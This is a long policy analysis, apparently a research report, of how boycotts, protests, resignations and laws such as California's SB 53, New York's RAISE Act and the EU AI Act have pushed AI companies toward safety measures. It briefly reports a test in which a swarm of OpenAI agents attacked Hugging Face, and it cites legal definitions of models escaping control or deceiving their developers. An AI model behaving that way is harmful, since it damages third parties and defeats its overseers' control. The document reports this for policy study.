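| Uninstalls on Saturday 28 February, compared with the day before | +295% |
| Average daily uninstalls, 28 February to 3 March, compared with the previous 30 days | +200% |
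| One-star reviews on Saturday, compared with the day before | +775% |
| Website visits on Sunday 1 March, compared with a week earlier | −17% |
| Daily app users, compared with a week earlier | −2% |

The last figure is probably the most relevant to revenue, and it is far smaller than the first. Uninstalls can quadruple in a day and still involve a small share of a large user base. Worldwide, daily use of the app even rose by 3% on the Monday.

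QuitGPT counted more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this includes anyone who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers and annualised revenue of $25 billion at the end of that February. If all 2.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for a full year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, or 2.4% of its revenue. If only the first 17,000 had done so, it would have lost about $4 million. The actual loss was probably far below $600 million.

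OpenAI's own staff were also putting pressure on it at the time. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a research scientist, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Altman had also said beforehand that he supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which made the first version of the contract hard to defend. No available figure separates the effect of the users from that of the employees. But the employees and the damage to OpenAI's reputation seem more likely to have moved Altman than the cancellations, because little revenue was at stake in those three days.

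Some users did move to Claude, but it is hard to say how many. In surveys of American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, 3.0% had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The first survey took place after the Pentagon deal, so there is no baseline from before the boycott, and the rise is barely statistically significant. TechRadar (2026) reports that Claude's share of website visits from chatbots, as tracked by Statcounter, more than doubled in March to 2.91% and then slipped to 2.66% in April. Card payments suggest a longer trend, with the number of consumers paying for Claude growing by 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But people had plenty of other reasons to try Claude during those months.

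Brockman's political spending, one of the boycott's original grievances, continued. QuitGPT's organisers have since turned to politicians. Their *Bleeding the Future* asks candidates to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped set up and that opposes AI regulation.

Customers can get quick results from an AI company, but they sometimes want the riskier product. Protests from users attached to GPT-4o forced OpenAI to restore the model after removing it from ChatGPT in August 2025. The concession lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model again with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Restoring the model may not have helped safety, since OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

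### A pause, if everyone else pauses

A developer that slows down alone will fall behind, so the protest group Stop the AI Race has tried a demand that is easier to accept. It wants each chief executive to promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major developer does the same, with independent auditors checking. A company that makes this promise gives up almost nothing until its rivals have made it too.

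The group traces its progress to a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025, which had the same main demand. Four months later, at Davos, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, according to Stop The AI Race. The protest may have drawn attention to the question, but Hassabis's remark did not commit DeepMind to a pause.

On 21 March 2026 the group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its event page lists 189 attendees, and *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens outside Anthropic. Before a second march in July, Trazzi, the organiser, expected about 200 people from 13 groups. He still wanted the same commitment, and complained that chief executives who say what they "expect" to do haven't committed to anything.

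By then the companies had started to talk about slowing down, though mostly as something for governments to arrange. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and the company endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but it did not bind any of the signatories' employers to slow down.

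In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models and committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies, and said some of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf himself was unimpressed, partly because Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from a general slowdown than its rivals do. Karpf also did not think the industry should be left to regulate itself.

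In November, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic did delay a training run that month, but for far less time than the protesters wanted and without waiting for its rivals.

The companies' statements from June onwards followed the March protest, but Amodei gave two other reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The two marches had not made a developer pause model training, but Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

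In the week after Amodei's first essay, Stop the AI Race planned a march past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall, where it would ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, explained that both companies' chief executives had called for government intervention and that the federal government had not yet responded.

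### Resignations

Researchers can hurt AI companies in a way that protesters can't, by leaving. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. This made him harder to dismiss, since he no longer had anything to gain from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's technology was.

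Amodei's first essay was out by 12 September, when Puel (2026) published a French translation in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. That was within three days of Coxon's resignation, as fast as OpenAI's change to its Pentagon contract. But Coxon had criticised the whole industry's course, and outside evaluators were a much narrower response. Amodei had also already signed the July statement, and his three-step plan for the industry probably took more than three days to prepare. The resignation may have affected when the essay appeared or how urgent it sounded, but the timing is much weaker evidence that Coxon changed Anthropic's policy.

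By November Anthropic had begun to act on the policy by working with embedded evaluators. Amodei had suggested METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, as one group for the role. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every developer to spend too little on safety. People who leave a company can still have some influence over it if it then gives outside evaluators access.

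David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company at the start of October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. That would mean changing much of how a developer works, which even a willing company could not do in a week.

Five days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, tried to turn individual departures into a movement with an open letter headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Coxon, Benton and Robinson had already left, so the letter didn't cause their exits. Its effect on staffing is unknown without a count of safety researchers who left, or turned down offers,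 before and after 8 October.

Some evidence suggests the approach could work. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He writes that those companies almost always became "much more interested" in the practice once a few candidates had said so. The story flatters Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness, but it fits the speed with which OpenAI gave way on its exit terms. It also suggests a weakness in Bengio's appeal, because a company learns less about what to change from someone who leaves the industry altogether than from a candidate who chooses a rival over one practice. And if the most worried employees all leave, there may be nobody inside to sign the next statement or object to the next contract.

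### Which demands companies met

The times below run from the first public pressure unless the table says otherwise.

| Case | Demand | Main source of pressure | Time to answer | What the company granted | Credit due to the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit terms, 2024 | Let former staff speak | Leaked documents, staff | 1 day; concession in 6 | Most of it, except mutual clauses | High |
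| Cognition, 2024 | A safety policy | Public criticism | Unclear | Unclear; it has rules for its users | Unproven |
| Gemini model card, spring 2025 | Publish the safety report | Reporters | 13 days from first interview to card | A card, with outside testers unnamed | Moderate |
| Parliamentarians' letter, August 2025 | A timetable for future reports | Politicians, PauseAI | Same day | One fact about testing, no timetable | High for the fact |
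| OpenAI restructuring, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | Attorneys general | About 4 months from the plan | Control kept, profit caps removed | Shared with the officials |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Staff, users | 3 days | Surveillance limits only | Shared; boycott's part probably small |
| Conditional pause, 2025–26 | Promise to stop if rivals do | Marches | About 4 months to a remark by Hassabis | No promise; Amodei rejected a pause | Low |
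| Resignations, autumn 2026 | A safer course for the industry | Loss of staff | 3 days to Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Possible effect on timing |

Companies met demands for disclosure and for changes to contract terms within days or weeks, though usually only in part. No campaign won a binding promise to slow down, even a conditional one that would have required very little at first. Campaigns over control of OpenAI had intermediate success, which took months and depended on officials who could block the deal.

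Eight cases can't establish a success rate, particularly when they include the best-known wins and leave out small campaigns that companies ignored. The difference between the kinds of demand is still large enough to take seriously, and cost explains much of it. Campaigns may also have succeeded partly because they could often hold a company to something it had already said. Google had promised to report on its safety tests, Altman had backed Anthropic's limits before signing a contract without them, and OpenAI had been a charity since its founding. The people who marched for a pause in March 2026 had no earlier promise to pause that they could hold anyone to.

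## What have campaigns for AI laws won, and how quickly?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred large developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. That was more than any campaign against a company has won, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union had already passed its AI Act, which gained a chapter on models like ChatGPT after it was first proposed.

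### SB 1047, February to September 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an early test, under which developers would have had to decide whether they could reasonably believe that a model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to one, even after later modification. By August legislators had replaced that test with a duty to take reasonable care. They also gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models before a committee vote, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

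The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes the model committed with limited human oversight.

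If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model, and from using it internally except for purposes such as training and testing. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

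The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation or award damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that they help to write it and campaign for it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They issued a joint statement of disappointment on the day Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, also supported the bill. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, 2024). The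 state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wrote that any law had to be based on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

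These reasons don't explain well why Newsom later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 is arguably less adaptable than SB 1047, which told a state agency to update its threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The objection about strict standards explains his decision better, since SB 53 sets almost no standards for how safe a model has to be. His decision probably depended more on what the bill required of developers than on how it determined which developers to cover.

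### How SB 53 passed

The campaign made some progress despite the veto. At the same time as the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. In their final report in June 2025, they recommended more transparency from developers, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out some of those recommendations.

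Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report was ready. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, before most of its important provisions had been added. Wiener added the duty to publish safety protocols in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly passed the expanded bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate approved it 29 to 8 the next day, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

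Those totals are close to the ones for SB 1047, which passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The weaker bill drew fewer votes against, particularly in the Assembly, but no more votes in favour. Weakening the bill gained the governor's signature. SB 1047 had needed that signature in 2024 too, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and the bill had fallen six votes short of that in the Assembly.

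Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with Secure AI Project. The floor analysis lists 48 supporters, including the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and The Midas Project, which had campaigned against Cognition. All eight listed opponents were business associations.

The sponsors still had to compromise. LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models* summarises a version of SB 53 that included annual audits by independent third parties, which the enacted law doesn't contain. In their letter of support, the sponsors also said the attorney general could update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations about the definition.

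### What SB 53 requires

Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

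The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries could matter a great deal, because a developer may use a powerful model in its own research for months before outsiders know it exists.

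Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

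The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as an incident under SB 1047 if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But because it apparently injured nobody, OpenAI would most likely have had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that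 it would have taken the same action anyway.

In 2024, OpenAI's staff took six days to get the company to drop its ban on former staff criticising it in public. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 took far longer to win but apply to every frontier developer. The two wins only partly overlap, since SB 53 protects reports to officials and certain colleagues.

SB 53 also set campaigners back, because it overrides any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. Stop the AI Race planned to ask San Francisco to enforce a pause in September 2026, but the city probably no longer had the power to do so.

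### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

Comparing SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, with the law he signed gives a rough measure of how much the proposal was weakened. The comparison understates the change, because legislators had already softened SB 1047 before they passed it.

| Provision | SB 1047, as sent to the governor | SB 53, as enacted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Published, with objective requirements an outsider could check | Published, describing the company's approach to ten topics | Weakened |
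| Care to prevent critical harm | Reasonable care required | No equivalent | Lost |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release, and little internal use | No equivalent | Lost |
| Full shutdown | Capability required before training | No equivalent | Lost |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must cover the use of outside assessors | Lost |
| Statement of compliance | Yearly, signed by a senior executive | No equivalent | Lost |
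| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No equivalent | Lost |
| Dedicated regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; existing offices receive reports | Lost |
| Results of risk assessments | Sent to the attorney general within 30 days of release | Summaries published by release day | Strengthened |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, with no injury needed | 15 days or 24 hours, mostly after an injury | Weakened |
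| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical risks | Weakened |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | Weakened |

Of the 12 provisions, seven disappeared, four became weaker and one became stronger. The regular summaries on internal use are new, since SB 1047 covered it through its restrictions and a yearly statement. This count gives a signed statement the same weight as a ban on release, so the kinds of provisions that survived are more informative than the number. Almost all of the surviving provisions concern information, and those that could have stopped a developer from training or releasing a model are gone.

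The fines in the table are hard to compare because they apply under different conditions. SB 1047 reserved its large fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a company that only failed to publish its protocol might have faced a court order but no fine. SB 53's fines suit a disclosure law better, because a large developer can be fined for a missing document even if nobody was hurt.

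### New York went the same way

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) dates from 27 March 2025. An early version required third-party auditors, but legislators dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). When the Senate passed the bill on 12 June, its sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars.

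The comparison suited the bill at that stage, when it required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the tech industry lobbied, Hochul sought to scale the bill back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed it on 19 December subject to the agreed changes, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

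| Provision | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Safeguards | Must put appropriate ones in place | Must publish a framework and follow it |
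| Incident reports | 72 hours, including thefts that injure nobody | 72 hours, with California's narrower definition |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office that can write rules, plus the attorney general |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amendments replaced most of the bill with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* fairly concludes that the core transparency requirements remained largely intact. The safety requirements did not, because developers can now choose their own safety measures as long as they publish a description of them and follow it.

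The change from computing costs to revenue also means that a start-up can spend billions of investors' money on training and, as in California, have only the basic duties until its revenue reaches the threshold. The original bill would have treated it as a large developer.

New York improved on California's law in a few ways. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, though it covers a narrower set of incidents. New York requires developers to explain "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework, while California requires them to explain how they "approach" it. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to pay for the new office that administers the law. Neither this bill nor the one passed in June includes whistleblower protections.

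In another concession, the amendments gave developers nine more months to comply. Under the original start date, they would have had to comply from about 19 March 2026.

### The EU's longer route to stronger duties

The European Commission, not campaigners, started the EU AI Act, proposing it on 21 April 2021 after several years of policy papers and parliamentary resolutions. The proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses. National governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*).

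Governments agreed their position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The two sides struck a deal that December. Parliament voted for the result in March 2024, and the EU completed the adoption in June, the date that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties arrived in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out:

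- Bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025.
- Duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.
- The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026.

Models on the market before the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

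Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. The duty to assess and reduce risks goes well beyond disclosure. If a developer falls short, the European Commission can demand access to the model, require safeguards, or have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission says it will normally try talking to the company first.

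Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). On OpenAI's annualised revenue of $25 billion in early 2026, 3% would be $750 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act describes these duties so briefly that a company may not know how many tests are enough. The code of practice clarifies some of this. Independent experts spent nine months drafting it, with comments from developers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI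 Code of Practice* (2025).

Its chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to the most advanced models. A signatory must define levels of risk, say which it considers acceptable and why, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. It must fully assess a model's risks before putting the model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

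This is the closest surviving equivalent to the ban in SB 1047, though each developer proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The code also sets stricter deadlines than California does. A company must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

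California still protects whistleblowers better. The experts who led the chapter's drafting called the existing legal protections limited and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI.

### How long each law took

The months below run from the formal proposal, and leave out the time that advocates or officials spent preparing it.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | First binding duty | Months to signature | Months to first duty |
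|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed after 8 months | None | – | – |
| SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 20 | 23 |
| RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 9 | 21 |
| EU AI Act, bans | 21 April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 38 | 45 |
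| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 38 | 51 |

For SB 53, the 23-month figure is probably the fairest, because the campaign, the senator and two of the three sponsors carried over from SB 1047. The EU figure of 51 months overstates the time in one respect, since the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The first duties on those models took effect about 26 months after Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. But the Commission could not punish developers until a year after that, which brings the total from the 2021 proposal to 63 months.

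Campaigns that asked companies for a document got results much faster than campaigns for laws. Google took 22 days to publish its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while California took nearly two years to require such reports, though Google's card covered only one model.

Both states also acted quickly, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act each taking 8 months and 22 days from introduction to signature. Most of the variation in timing came from the veto, which forced California's campaign to start again in a new session, and from the wait between signature and the first duty taking effect, which was three months in California and more than a year in New York.

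### Is SB 53 strong enough to matter?

In their letter to legislators, SB 53's sponsors called its requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They meant this to reassure anyone worried about the burden, but it is also a good reason to doubt that the law changes much. The legislature similarly noted in the law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks on their own.

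SB 53 may even discourage ambitious frameworks. A company can be fined for breaking a promise never to release a model above some level of risk, while a promise to "consider" the risk is hard to break, and both may comply with the law. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by requiring protocols to set out objective, detailed requirements. SB 53 has no such rule, so developers with careful lawyers may make vaguer commitments.

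Campaigners also won't be able to use the incident reports to press a particular developer over a particular accident, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals.

Supporters can reply that when reporting was voluntary, not all developers did it consistently, as the legislature found. Google's delay is an example, and a similar delay would now probably break the law. The law also requires things that few companies had volunteered to do, such as telling a state office about the risks of models they use internally.

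The larger claim is that disclosure prepares the way for stricter rules. Legislators will struggle to justify a ban if they don't know how often serious incidents happen, and Newsom complained in 2024 about the lack of an empirical basis. The first state reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due by 1 January 2027, along with advice on whether to change the law's definitions. The legislature also stated in SB 53 that it might one day need further legislation to cover smaller developers.

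New York is an early test of that claim, and the result is discouraging. Its legislators passed a stricter bill three months before California's SB 53 became law, but Governor Hochul then used SB 53 as the model for weakening it, which limited how strict New York's law could be. SB 53 may also have saved the bill, since Hochul was under pressure from the industry and might otherwise have vetoed it, as Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in California.

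SB 53 is a win for people who want to know what AI developers are doing, but it does almost nothing for those who want to stop them. The duty to reduce risk in EU law is a better precedent for stopping them, if the Commission is willing to use its powers. Campaigners who want more disclosure have an easier option in New York, where the new office can require it without another vote in the legislature.

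## Do AI companies keep what they promise?

On average, AI companies have published evidence of keeping about half of their promises to the White House. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

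A zero on a question means only that the researchers found no public proof. The company may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything, and the researchers left out leaks and press reports. This limit matters most for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies scored 17% on average for protecting them, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those companies hardly develop models, and others may have had good security but chosen not to describe it.

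The scores can also be too generous. For example, even a company with a small research team could earn full marks for advancing AI safety research. The audit also can't distinguish what companies did because of the promise from what they would have done anyway.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise by the deadline. By November 2025 there were 20 signatories, and eight of them, including all three from China, still hadn't published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies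 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12 companies that have published one.

A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural for such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

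The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey that four companies did not return. The institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it could not assess some things, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights.

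The institute also campaigns. It scores companies partly on whether they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and on whether they answer the institute's own survey. One reviewer leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The grades also cover safety practice in general, so a company that has made no promises can still get a failing grade.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. This finding is more useful than the index's grades for judging whether companies keep their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

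### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months. It came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When staff learned in 2018 that Google was working on it, thousands signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

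Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then Google shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. Its staff had also lost much of the influence they had in 2018. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

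Other promises lasted for less time:

| Promise | Made | Withdrawn or weakened | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI: required safeguards, with no exception for rivals' conduct | December 2023 | April 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
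| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |

OpenAI pledged a research team a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and former employees told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

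Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, which it called its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy linked the required safeguards to what a model could do, and implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research group GovAI, describe several other losses:

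- Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- Anthropic no longer promises a written case that it has reduced the risks once a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one.
- The policy now specifies safeguards for only the next level of capability, where it had previously covered two.

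Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using. It also promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It promised a roadmap of safety goals too, but calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments".

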